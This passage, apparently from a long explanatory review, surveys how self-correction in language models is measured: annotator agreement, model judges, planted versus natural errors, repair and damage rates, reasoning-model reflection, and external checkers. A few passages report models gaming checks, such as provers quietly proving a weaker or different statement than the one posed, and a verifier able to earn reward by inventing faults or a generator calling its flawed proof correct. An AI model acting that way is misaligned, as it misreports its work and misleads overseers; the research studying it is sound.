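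Three annotators marked the first wrong step and the type of error for *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of logic and science problems. All three agreed on 72% to 92% of cases, depending on the group of problems, and the researchers discarded about 15% of the material. During the review, annotators whose labels conflicted could see one another's labels and reasons, which may help them correct real mistakes but can also make them conform.

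Annotators may also agree more on slips than on misunderstandings. Annotators for *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) looked for defects in the work of coding agents. Their overall agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It was 0.77 for duplicated steps, which are visible locally, and lower for structural defects. These defects aren't reasoning errors, but identifying structural defects, like telling a wrong plan from a misreading, requires judging the whole trace.

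The layout of a trace also affects how well people find errors in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people look for planted errors in solutions by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants picked the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of correct traces. With solutions built on a general template, they found only 52.2% of the faulty steps. When the model split the problem into subproblems, they found 90.5% but wrongly reported errors in 20.8% of correct traces. The participants came from university classes and needed no particular expertise, so trained labellers would probably do better, but a plain layout still seems the safest choice.

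### Can models do the labelling?

Long traces take a lot of work to label by hand. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), traces on a 2026 mathematics competition averaged about 13,000 tokens, and one model's 1,920 traces contained 295,453 steps. A panel of four other models labelled the faults, so no model graded its own traces. This avoids one weakness of Li's study, in which each model classified its own errors, but the panel's labels may still be wrong.

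Simpler software does badly at this task. A classifier that Hegde trained to predict the type of failure from the trace was right on 59% of the test questions. On the training questions, it recognised 69.2% of wrong plans but only 42.5% of calculation errors and 38.2% of misreadings. These figures measure how often the classifier agreed with labels assigned by a set of rules, not by people.

Language models may judge a reasoning trace mainly by its answer. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) made controlled changes to 720 correct solutions and had three models accept or reject each version. The table shows the share each model accepted.

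| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed throughout the trace | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the three judges reacted noticeably to a wrong number in the middle of a trace. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most wrong final answers, but they accepted more of them when the trace also contained the wrong value. A misreading produces the same agreement between trace and answer, so it may mislead these judges in a similar way. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check whether every altered number affected later steps, so some of the mid-trace changes may have been harmless. They also point out that two judges can agree for the wrong reason if both follow the final answer.

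Judges may also catch some kinds of error more readily than others. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), models judging sequences of clinical actions told faulty sequences from clean ones more easily when the fault was a wrong dose, unit or patient identifier than when a step was missing or the evidence was misused. But a wrongly reported clinical value was among the hardest faults to catch, so wrong numbers aren't always easy to catch. In *C2-Faith* (2026), judges were better at detecting that a step was faulty than at locating it, even when they got credit for coming within two steps.

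A model judge's results depend heavily on its instructions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a judge found 48 percentage points more of the omissions when it was given definitions of omission, contradiction and hallucination than when it was asked only about factual or logical errors. False alarms on clean traces didn't increase. An evaluator should therefore give model judges the definitions as well as the reference solution, and compare their labels with human ones separately for each error type, because an average over all types could hide that a judge misses most misreadings.

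### Planting errors

Error injection avoids the labelling problem because the researcher who inserts an error knows what it is and where it is. Slips are easy to insert. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed a number or reversed an operator in correct GSM8K solutions, then had Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, continue from that point.

Zhang and colleagues' results show why evaluators need to control for an error's position. In four-step solutions, changing a number lowered final accuracy by 14.6 points at step two, 29.6 at step three and 51.7 at step four. They suggest that the model becomes committed to its reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that an error in the last step leaves little room to recover. Either way, if an evaluator planted misreadings at the start of traces and slips near the end, the effect of position could be mistaken for a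 difference between the two types of error.

Planted slips can also be much easier to detect than natural ones, even when they look the same. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three very small models on examples of planted errors followed by corrections. They then cut traces off just after the first error and had the models continue them. Some of these errors were planted, and others came from versions of the same models trained only on correct examples.

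| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The planted multiplication errors were realistic in form. For each model, the program that planted them had 10,000 tries at reproducing each of 100 natural errors, and it reproduced at least 95% of them exactly. But planted and natural errors occur in different contexts. A planted error usually falls at a step the model would have got right, so the model can easily produce the correct step. Natural errors occur where the model is prone to go wrong, and the same weakness can affect its check.

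The gap also appears in longer reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito had small models judge reasoning traces on maths problems. For traces by GPT-OSS-120B, the judges' F1 score was 0.832 when a larger model had planted a wrong answer and 0.470 when the errors were natural. The natural errors came from problems that most of the tested models had failed, so greater difficulty explains some of the drop.

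Planted misreadings are rare. The closest case here is the "incorrect premise" that Lim and colleagues inserted, a fact or assumption that contradicts the problem or an earlier step. It is only a partial match, because a premise that contradicts an earlier step creates a visible conflict in the trace, while a true misreading may not.

Changing the question instead of the trace would be a more faithful method. An evaluator could have the model solve a version in which Janet eats three eggs and bakes with four each week, then attach that solution to the original question. This would produce a consistent trace with a known misreading. But if the model reads the original question correctly, it would find this error more easily than one of its own. Repair rates for planted misreadings would then be too high, just as they can be for planted slips.

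The main result should therefore come from natural errors, with planted errors as a check on the method. *Self-Correction Bench* usefully progresses from trivial planted errors such as 1 + 1 = 3, to planted errors in GSM8K solutions, to natural errors by models. If a loop repairs planted errors but not natural ones, the planted results are weak evidence of how it will perform in use.

### What to compare the repair rate with

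For each type of error, the useful figure is how much a self-checking loop's repair rate exceeds that of fresh attempts. A loop that repairs 50% of slips and 10% of misreadings appears to confirm the common claim, but fresh attempts might fix 48% of the same slips and 10% of the same misreadings. The loop's advantage would then be two percentage points for slips and zero for misreadings.

The comparison between self-checking and fresh attempts should allow each the same number of tokens. In one round of self-checking, the model may reread the question and its trace, then write a critique and a new solution, which can use as many tokens as two or more fresh attempts. The evaluator also needs a rule, usable in practice, for choosing among the fresh attempts, such as taking the most common answer. Hegde warns against counting a question as solved whenever either of two answers is right, because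 choosing between them would require the reference answer.

The evaluator should report R separately for each type of error. The damage rate, D, can't be divided this way because right answers have no error type. The evaluator should still report D for every loop and prompt, and calculate it over all the right answers, including those the checker left alone. If the loop gives different instructions for suspected slips and suspected misreadings, the evaluator can also report the damage from each instruction.

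An evaluator with a small sample should report confidence intervals. A standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) runs from 30% to 70% for ten repairs out of 20, and from 3% to 30% for two out of 20. Traces for the same question aren't independent, so the evaluator should use one per question or calculate the intervals by resampling whole questions.

### How many errors are enough?

The number of errors needed depends on the gap between the repair rates. For two true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the usual approximation for the number of errors of each type is

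n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one where none exists.

| True repair rates | Errors needed of each type |
|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | About 20 |
| 78% and 54% | About 60 |
| 30% and 20% | About 290 |

The middle row matches the gap in *CyberCorrect* between planted arithmetic errors and false premises. That experiment had 120 of each, so its main problem was what the labels meant, not the sample size.

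Mislabelling increases the number of errors needed to detect a difference between slips and misreadings. Suppose self-checking corrects 50% of slips and 10% of misreadings, but 15% of the errors in each labelled group belong in the other. The measured correction rates become 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 10% = 44% for slips and 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 50% = 16% for misreadings. Detecting this smaller gap takes about 40 errors of each type instead of 20.

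Comparing a loop with fresh attempts can require fewer errors if both methods are tried on the same ones, because each error serves as its own control. McNemar's test, which is used for such pairs, counts only the errors that one method repaired and the other didn't. Detecting a small gain still takes a large sample. On 1,068 failures, Hegde found that retries guided by a diagnosis of the error repaired 18.5% and plain retries 15.1%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With the 94 pairs available from the test questions, the comparison would have detected a true difference of five percentage points only 14% of the time.

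Strong models make so few errors that it is hard to collect enough of them. Calculation errors within a good plan made up 12.7% of the LLaMA-2 failures that Hegde classified. If a model that solves 95% of its questions had the same mix, an evaluator would need about 3,150 questions to find 20 such slips and about 46,000 to find 290. The GSM8K test set has only 1,319 questions. Harder questions produce more errors but also more disagreement about where the errors are, as the *ProcessBench* annotations show.

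## Does training a model to check itself change the result?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers prompted the models to check their work. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 do this unprompted, partway through a long reasoning trace, and reinforcement learning shapes how they do it. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, a program compares each final answer with the answer key, and traces that ended correctly become more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a remark like "Wait, let me recompute that" becomes more common only if traces that contain it tend to reach the correct answer.

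Rewarding correct answers discourages both misread questions and slips, since both usually lead to wrong answers. But a model can earn this reward by solving the problem correctly the first time, without learning to correct its mistakes.

Rounds of checking are also harder to count in a reasoning model than in a prompted loop, where answering and reviewing are clearly separate steps. A reasoning model may recheck a subtraction one line later, try a second method, propose an answer, reconsider it, and propose the same answer again. Researchers have to decide which of these steps count as checks, and their conclusions depend heavily on that choice.

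### After the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran eight open reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and collected 3,427 traces from each model. The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Another language model marked every line that stated an answer to the question. Kang and colleagues called the text between one stated answer and the next a reflection, which is the closest equivalent of a round.

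More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another correct way of writing it. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. When small classifiers stopped Qwen3-8B after its first or third answer, it used 24.5% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

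The 2% figure is not a repair rate, because it is a share of all reflections, including the many that follow a right answer. The accuracy figures allow a better estimate:

net repair = (final accuracy − first-answer accuracy) ÷ (100% − first-answer accuracy)

The formula subtracts the right answers that reflection made wrong, so R must be at least as high as the result. The table applies the formula to the average over all five sets, to AIME 2024 (one of the harder sets), and to MATH-500 (an easier set drawn from the MATH test questions).

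| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net repair, five sets | Net repair, AIME 2024 | Net repair, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | −3% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 2% | 29% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 0% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 9% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 7% | 34% |
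| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 2% | 67% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 2% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 4% | 67% |

"Rarely corrective" fits AIME 2024 but not MATH-500, where reflection repaired 29% to 67% of wrong first answers. Some of those repairs may not be real, because an intermediate result mistaken for a first answer would look like an error that was later fixed. People who checked a sample of the marked answers found about 6% faulty, and Qwen3-8B had only 39 wrong first answers on MATH-500, so a few such mistakes could inflate its repair rate. The models also reflected more on MATH-500, where they needed it less. Magistral, for example, stated 9.3 answers per trace there and 3.9 on AIME 2024.

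Training on traces full of reflection improves models, so Kang and colleagues tested where the improvement comes from. They cut correct traces off after the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each version. Every version had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest traces covered half as many problems as the one with the shortest.

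Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for 0.3. When the training traces came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-8B, first answers accounted for 2.65 points and reflection for 1.15, so reflection's contribution isn't always negligible. In two other models, reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers, which rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1.

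Training on more examples of successful repair barely changed how often the models corrected their wrong answers. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces in which a wrong answer became right, from none to all. After training, the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen. They suggest that reflective traces help because they show several routes to the same answer, which makes a model better at solving problems in the first place. They don't report which kinds of error the reflections repaired.

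### Before the first answer

A reasoning model also checks individual steps on the way to an answer. *ReasoningFlow* found 19.1 of these local checks per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a finished answer. In one chemistry trace, a model calculated the weight of a group of atoms as 31, recalculated it as 45, and continued with the correct number.

When models explicitly corrected an earlier step, the share of sound steps rose from 64% to 84%. Of the corrected steps, 20% contributed to a right final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. These figures cover only the steps that the models chose to correct, not the slips they missed, so they don't measure the share of slips that get fixed. Many of the corrections also had nothing to fix, since 64% of the original steps were already sound.

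Steps that reasoning models doubted were more likely to be wrong, but many were sound. On maths and science problems, 78.1% of the steps the models commented on favourably were sound, compared with 66.2% of those they were unsure about and 45.6% of those they criticised. Language models did most of the labelling for these results, including judging which steps were sound, although people checked samples.

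The two sets of findings are compatible because Kang and colleagues count only the corrections a model makes after first stating an answer. Suppose a model makes a slip on line 40, corrects it on line 43, and gives its first answer, which is correct, on line 200. *ReasoningFlow* would record a useful correction, while Kang and colleagues would record a correct first answer and no repair. A reasoning model's first answer has therefore already been checked, unlike the first answer in most prompted loops.

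More local checking doesn't obviously explain the training results. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the models gave more accurate first answers without using more tokens to reach them. If they had learned to check more steps, they would probably have written more before the first answer.

Local checks could still change which errors are left for a final review. They mostly compare a step with its neighbours, which should expose a slip more often than a misreading. Suppose a model makes 30 slips and 10 misreadings, and local checks fix 24 of the slips but only one misreading. That leaves six slips and nine misreadings, so misreadings rise from 25% to 60% of the errors. A final review that repairs half of all slips and a tenth of misreadings would fix 40% of the original errors but only 26% of the remaining ones.

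These counts are invented, and neither Kang and colleagues' results nor the *ReasoningFlow* findings separate slips from misreadings. But if real errors behave this way, it would help explain why Tie and colleagues found little gain from adding a prompted loop to a reasoning model. Most of the errors left for the loop to fix would already have survived one kind of check.

### When a right answer turns wrong

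Continued reasoning can also make a model lose a right answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) studied five models that reason about images. They cut each reasoning trace after every step and made the model answer immediately, to see when it could first give the right answer and whether it later lost it. Stopping every trace at the first right answer would have raised average accuracy by nearly 10 points, but that requires already knowing the right answer.

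The researchers then had another model, Qwen3.6-35B, classify what went wrong in 4,842 traces in which a model had reached a right answer and then lost it. Across the combinations of model and test, calculation errors made up 0 to 20.6% of cases and were never the largest group. Logic errors made up as much as 70.9%, and visual errors as much as 73.8%. In one example, a model correctly counted six missing bricks in a picture, then misread the right-hand side as missing two and changed its answer to five, which was consistent with the misreading.

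Visual errors of this kind resemble misreadings, because the model changes how it interprets the information in the question. The calculation group also includes choosing the wrong formula, which is closer to a wrong plan. Without those cases, the gap between visual and calculation errors would be wider still. But many questions about pictures involve little arithmetic, which limits how many calculation errors can occur. On MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, calculation errors made up 11% to 21% of cases. Caldarella and colleagues give no such breakdown for text problems.

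They report how often models reached a right answer on text problems and then lost it. Qwen3 did so on 22.1% of the questions in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on 33.3% of those from AIME 2025. Kang and colleagues found far less change between answers, probably because they counted only those the model chose to state. Forcing an answer after each of more than 100 steps gives the model many chances to reach the right one by luck.

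Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the main explanation, because on the visual tests the models lost right answers more often without answer options (24% of solved questions) than with them (11%). Even so, some of these right answers may have been guesses that the model had no reason to keep. Reasoning less didn't prevent the losses. When the researchers stopped each trace once its answer had stayed the same for two steps, the average length fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but the share of questions on which a model lost a right answer rose from 10.1% to 14.1%.

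### Starting from the wrong question

Researchers can create something close to a misreading by giving a model a solution to a slightly different question. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* with 2,064 questions in maths, science and programming. o4-mini altered each question so that its answer changed, and a reasoning model solved the altered version. The researchers then placed that reasoning at the start of the tested model's own trace and had the model continue with the original question.

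In one case, the task is to find the value of a degree 5 polynomial at 8, given some of its values. The planted text instead finds the value of a degree 3 polynomial at 6. Yang and colleagues call such text "misdirecting". They also planted empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, and incorrect solutions to the right question. The main tests used five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

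When asked directly, most of the models could tell that misdirecting text solved a different question, but they were much worse at recovering from it. Accuracy fell for every type of planted text, especially unrelated reasoning, incorrect solutions and complete misdirecting solutions. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. The first tenth of a misdirecting solution did less harm than the whole solution, which suggests that a misreading is easier to recover from before the model has based much reasoning on it.

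Yang and colleagues also added "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the planted text. This comes close to testing whether the cue that reduced blind spots in *Self-Correction Bench* also works on misreadings. When the planted text was a complete misdirecting solution or an incorrect solution, the added phrase raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but at best to about half of its original level. Telling the model in the prompt to look for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points.

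The cue therefore seems to help with misreadings, but not nearly enough. Planted misreadings are also an imperfect substitute for real ones. The model may have understood the question before the researchers inserted text into its trace, which should make recovery easier. But a complete planted solution ends with a stated answer, which may encourage the model to stop there.

The researchers also read 30 failures and 30 successes from trials where they had planted the opening of an unrelated solution in the 70-billion-parameter model's reasoning. In 29 of the failures, the model re-evaluated its reasoning at least once, but only within the line of thought it was already following, without going back to the question. In 16 of the successes, it noticed that it was working on the wrong question, and in one of these it wrote that it must have misread the original.

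Even noticing an error may not be enough to fix it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes a test on the Game of 24 in which models correctly judged a draft to be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without a draft. Models in Nvidia's Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than they did without one. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that models can receive good feedback without making full use of it.

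### Rewarding the check itself

If rewarding right answers mainly improves the first attempt, developers can try rewarding the check or the correction directly. An early system, SCoRe, used reinforcement learning over two attempts at each problem. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that on MATH, changes from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. The repair rate rose from 9.5% to 14.5%, a smaller improvement. After training, the second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than the first.

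In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained small models on a few thousand examples of solving, checking and retrying, then used reinforcement learning. With a reward for the final answer, reinforcement learning raised R from 6.5% to 13.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and cut D from 2.0% to 1.0%. For Qwen2-7B, R hardly changed (20.0% to 19.6%), but D fell from 8.4% to 3.9%.

Ma and colleagues trained their models to check an answer by testing it against the question rather than by solving the problem again. For example, if 27 plus twice a number is 39 and the proposed answer is 6, the model works out 27 + 12 and checks whether the result is 39. As with ProCo, the model can still misread the condition it tests. The repair rates for SCoRe and S2R combine all kinds of error.

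Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, removed the reward for solving altogether. Their training repeats four steps:

1. The model answers each problem in a batch several times.
2. A program marks every answer right or wrong against the reference.
3. The researchers select equal numbers of right and wrong answers from a range of problems.
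4. The model judges those answers and earns a reward for each correct verdict.

They compared this with ordinary training on the same problems, in which the model earns a reward for right answers. The table gives averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
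| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training models to judge solutions produced about the same problem-solving accuracy as training them to solve problems, with much shorter traces. Alternating between the two raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points over training to solve alone. Training to solve improved judging less reliably. When the models judged another model's solutions, it barely changed the smallest model's accuracy and made the 3B model worse, although it helped the 7B model almost as much as training to judge did.

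To test whether the models had also learned to repair errors, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems. Models trained to judge reached the right answer from these partial solutions more often than models trained to solve. But the results don't distinguish between types of mistake, and planted errors can be much easier to notice than natural ones.

The training is less likely to help with persistent misreadings because of how its problems are selected. In step 3, the researchers discard every problem that the model answered wrongly each time, because such problems are usually too hard to teach it much. This would also remove any question whose wording misleads the model on every attempt, so the model would get no practice at recognising its most consistent misreadings.

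### Grading the grader

Rewards based on final answers can't train a model to write proofs, since many proof problems have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They set out to train a model to assess its own proofs honestly, in three stages.

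The first stage trains a verifier. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were generally sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score. It gets a higher reward the closer its score is to the mathematicians' score.

The verifier can earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The second stage therefore trains another model to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, which Shao and colleagues call meta-verification. Adding this model's assessment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, without making the verifier's proof scores less accurate.

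The third stage trains the generator, which writes a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. If the response follows the required format,

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the assessment

The verifier scores the proof, and meta-verification scores the quality of the assessment. The table shows the highest possible reward in each case.

| Proof score | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
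|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator receives some reward for reporting that its proof is flawed, but none for claiming that the same proof is correct. It receives the most reward for fixing the flaw before submitting, so training encourages it to look for flaws while it can still fix them.

As the generator improves, its errors become harder for the verifier to find. Shao and colleagues therefore ran many verifications of each new proof and used meta-verification to confirm the reported faults. They then trained the verifier on the confirmed results. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

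The finished model could improve its own proofs. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, average proof quality rose substantially as the researchers raised the limit from one attempt to eight, with the model using its own assessment to guide each revision. The verifier from the same training scored these proofs, so this improvement is weaker evidence than the contest results, which human experts marked. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

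The contest results required far more checking than an ordinary loop. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 assessments of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues don't report how much of the success came from repairing proofs and how much from having so many to choose from.

The scoring rules give 0 to a solution that doesn't address the required problem, but also to one with a fatal error or a severe omission. The published results are divided by contest and branch of mathematics, not by kind of error, so they don't show how many solutions failed because the model misread the problem. The same model wrote and checked the contest proofs, so it could have misread a problem the same way in both roles and passed a proof of the wrong statement. The experts' marks show that this didn't happen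 on the problems it solved, but not whether it misread any of them at first and then corrected itself.

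## Does an independent or mechanical checker catch misreadings?

In most of the loops so far, the same model solved the problem and judged the solution, so one misreading of the question could make both wrong, as it could in DeepSeekMath-V2. Software and other models don't inherit the solver's reading. But a checker can only find conflicts between the things it compares, and many outside checkers never compare the solution with the question.

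### Software that tests each equation

A computer algebra system is a program that evaluates and rearranges formulas. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, used one to check a language model's equations while the model was still writing:

1. A program scans the output for finished equations and splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c.
2. It skips definitions, and also equations whose two sides contain different symbols, since many of these state a condition to solve.
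3. The algebra system replaces any symbols with sample numbers and compares the two sides.
4. If the sides differ, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step. It then adds a note, phrased as the model's own remark, giving the two values and proposing to redo the step.
5. The model continues from the note. The program interrupts at most three times per question.

Each of three open models answered 2,700 easy to intermediate problems in symbolic mathematics, attempting every problem five times with the checks and five times without.

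| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Extra tokens | Answers interrupted | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 6% | 53.1% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 7% | 41.5% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 7% | 21.8% | 6.0 points |

This is the clearest evidence that catching slips improves accuracy. The unchecked runs are fresh attempts, so the comparison has the right baseline, and 7% more tokens would not have been enough for another attempt. Accuracy rose among answers in which the software found a fault and hardly changed among the rest. The smallest model's gain is the least certain, because the number of problems it solved all five times rose only from 254 to 255.

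For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that it solved on one to three of four other attempts. The model already had a workable approach to these problems but didn't always carry it out correctly. We would expect this if the checks mainly repaired local slips.

Some of the gain may come from the note's wording, because the note begins with "Wait", the word that greatly reduced blind spots in *Self-Correction Bench*. Inserting the same note at random steps would show how much the check itself adds.

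The software also flagged many answers that were right in the end. It found a fault in at most 72% of any model's wrong answers, so for Qwen3-30B, which got 37.6% of its unchecked answers wrong, about half of the flags must have been on right answers. Some of those answers probably contained a slip that the model later corrected. Other flags may have been false alarms, because an equation can depend on an assumption in the question. For example, √(x²) = x holds only if x isn't negative. These flags seem to have done little harm, perhaps because the model could still reach the same result after getting the note.

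The software checks each equation without reference to the question. It would reject 16 − 3 − 4 = 8 in Janet's egg problem but accept every line of the $30 misreading. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that misreadings, wrong strategies and sound calculations from a mistaken premise can all pass. Their test problems are also mostly formulas, which probably leave less to misread than a word problem like Janet's.

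### A second model as the checker

Another language model can read both the question and the solution, so it might notice that Janet eats three eggs every day. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of checker: the solver itself, another model from the same family, and a model from a different family. They tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of tasks that included mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge.

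They measured what they call verifier gain. Suppose a solver keeps making fresh attempts until the checker accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the share of accepted answers that are right is

a × s ÷ [a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − r)],

where a is the solver's accuracy, s is the checker's specificity and r is its recall. The verifier gain is this share minus a. In a trial with 12 of the models and up to ten attempts per problem, the formula predicted the actual gains well.

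The hypothetical checker from earlier has 85% specificity and 50% recall. With a solver that is right 60% of the time, 72% of the answers it accepts would be right, a gain of 12 points. If the checker shared more of the solver's mistakes and its recall fell to 20%, the gain would shrink to about one point, even with the same specificity.

On average, checkers from a different model family than the solver produced the largest gains, and self-checking produced the smallest. Stronger solvers were no better than weaker ones at improving their own answers. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

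Training for reasoning raised the average accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4% and made them much better at checking the work of models from other families, but it also made them more likely to accept their own errors. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from an added self-check because they have already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait", which indicate something like a check but not whether it worked, appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

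The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of an unrelated checker, for two reasons. A strong model that checks itself has little room to improve, since a solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points. When it checks other families, many of the solutions come from weaker models, whose errors are easier to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found. But the families were not fully independent, so truly unrelated checkers might do better. Alibaba made both Qwen families, and most of the DeepSeek models in the study were Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Models also favoured their own mistakes in Jin and colleagues' better-controlled comparison on medical images.

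Lu and colleagues did not sort the errors by kind, so none of this shows how often an unrelated model catches a misreading. In their tests, verification helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Checking an interpretation likewise takes much the same understanding as forming one, so changing the checker won't help much if the wording misleads most models.

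### Loops that write, check and revise proofs

Research mathematics is a harder test for checkers because there is no answer key and a proof can run to 20 pages. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name built from several copies of commercial models. In each round, a prover writes a complete proof. One verifier checks that the proof addresses the stated problem, covers all its parts and cites real results. If the proof passes, a second verifier checks it step by step. Another model then either accepts the proof or sends it back to the prover with the verifiers' reports.

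On harder problems, QED first writes a plan, then sorts each failure by how much of the work has to change. If the plan is sound but the proof contains errors, the prover tries again with the same plan. If the plan has gaps, QED revises it, and if the whole approach is flawed, QED starts a new one. QED therefore roughly separates execution errors from wrong plans.

QED checks for misread problems separately, because An and colleagues found that models sometimes proved a different statement from the one they were given. A model might strengthen an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove only a special case, then present the result as the original theorem. An and colleagues regard this as gaming the verifier, though it could also result from careless reading. QED's first verifier compares the original problem word by word with what the proof claims to prove, and rejects the proof if anything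 differs.

This comparison targets misreadings more directly than any check of the steps could, but it only catches those that show up in the wording. It would miss a proof that copies the problem exactly and then uses one of its terms in the wrong sense.

In An and colleagues' earliest attempts, the same model wrote and verified proofs in separate conversations. Although the verifier couldn't see the prover's private reasoning, it often missed subtle flaws and accepted bad proofs. An and colleagues concluded that the prover and verifier shared habits of reasoning, which fits what Lu and colleagues found.

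QED's later record complicates that conclusion. In runs where GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, both wrote and verified the proofs, the verifier accepted 17 of 214, and mathematicians agreed with all 17 verdicts. Evidently, a checker can still work when it uses the same model as the writer, if it runs in a fresh conversation, follows a strict list of checks and is strong enough. But with only 17 acceptances, the 95% interval for the rate of wrong acceptances runs from 0 to 18%. The record also doesn't show how many sound proofs the verifier rejected.

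### Aletheia and 700 open problems

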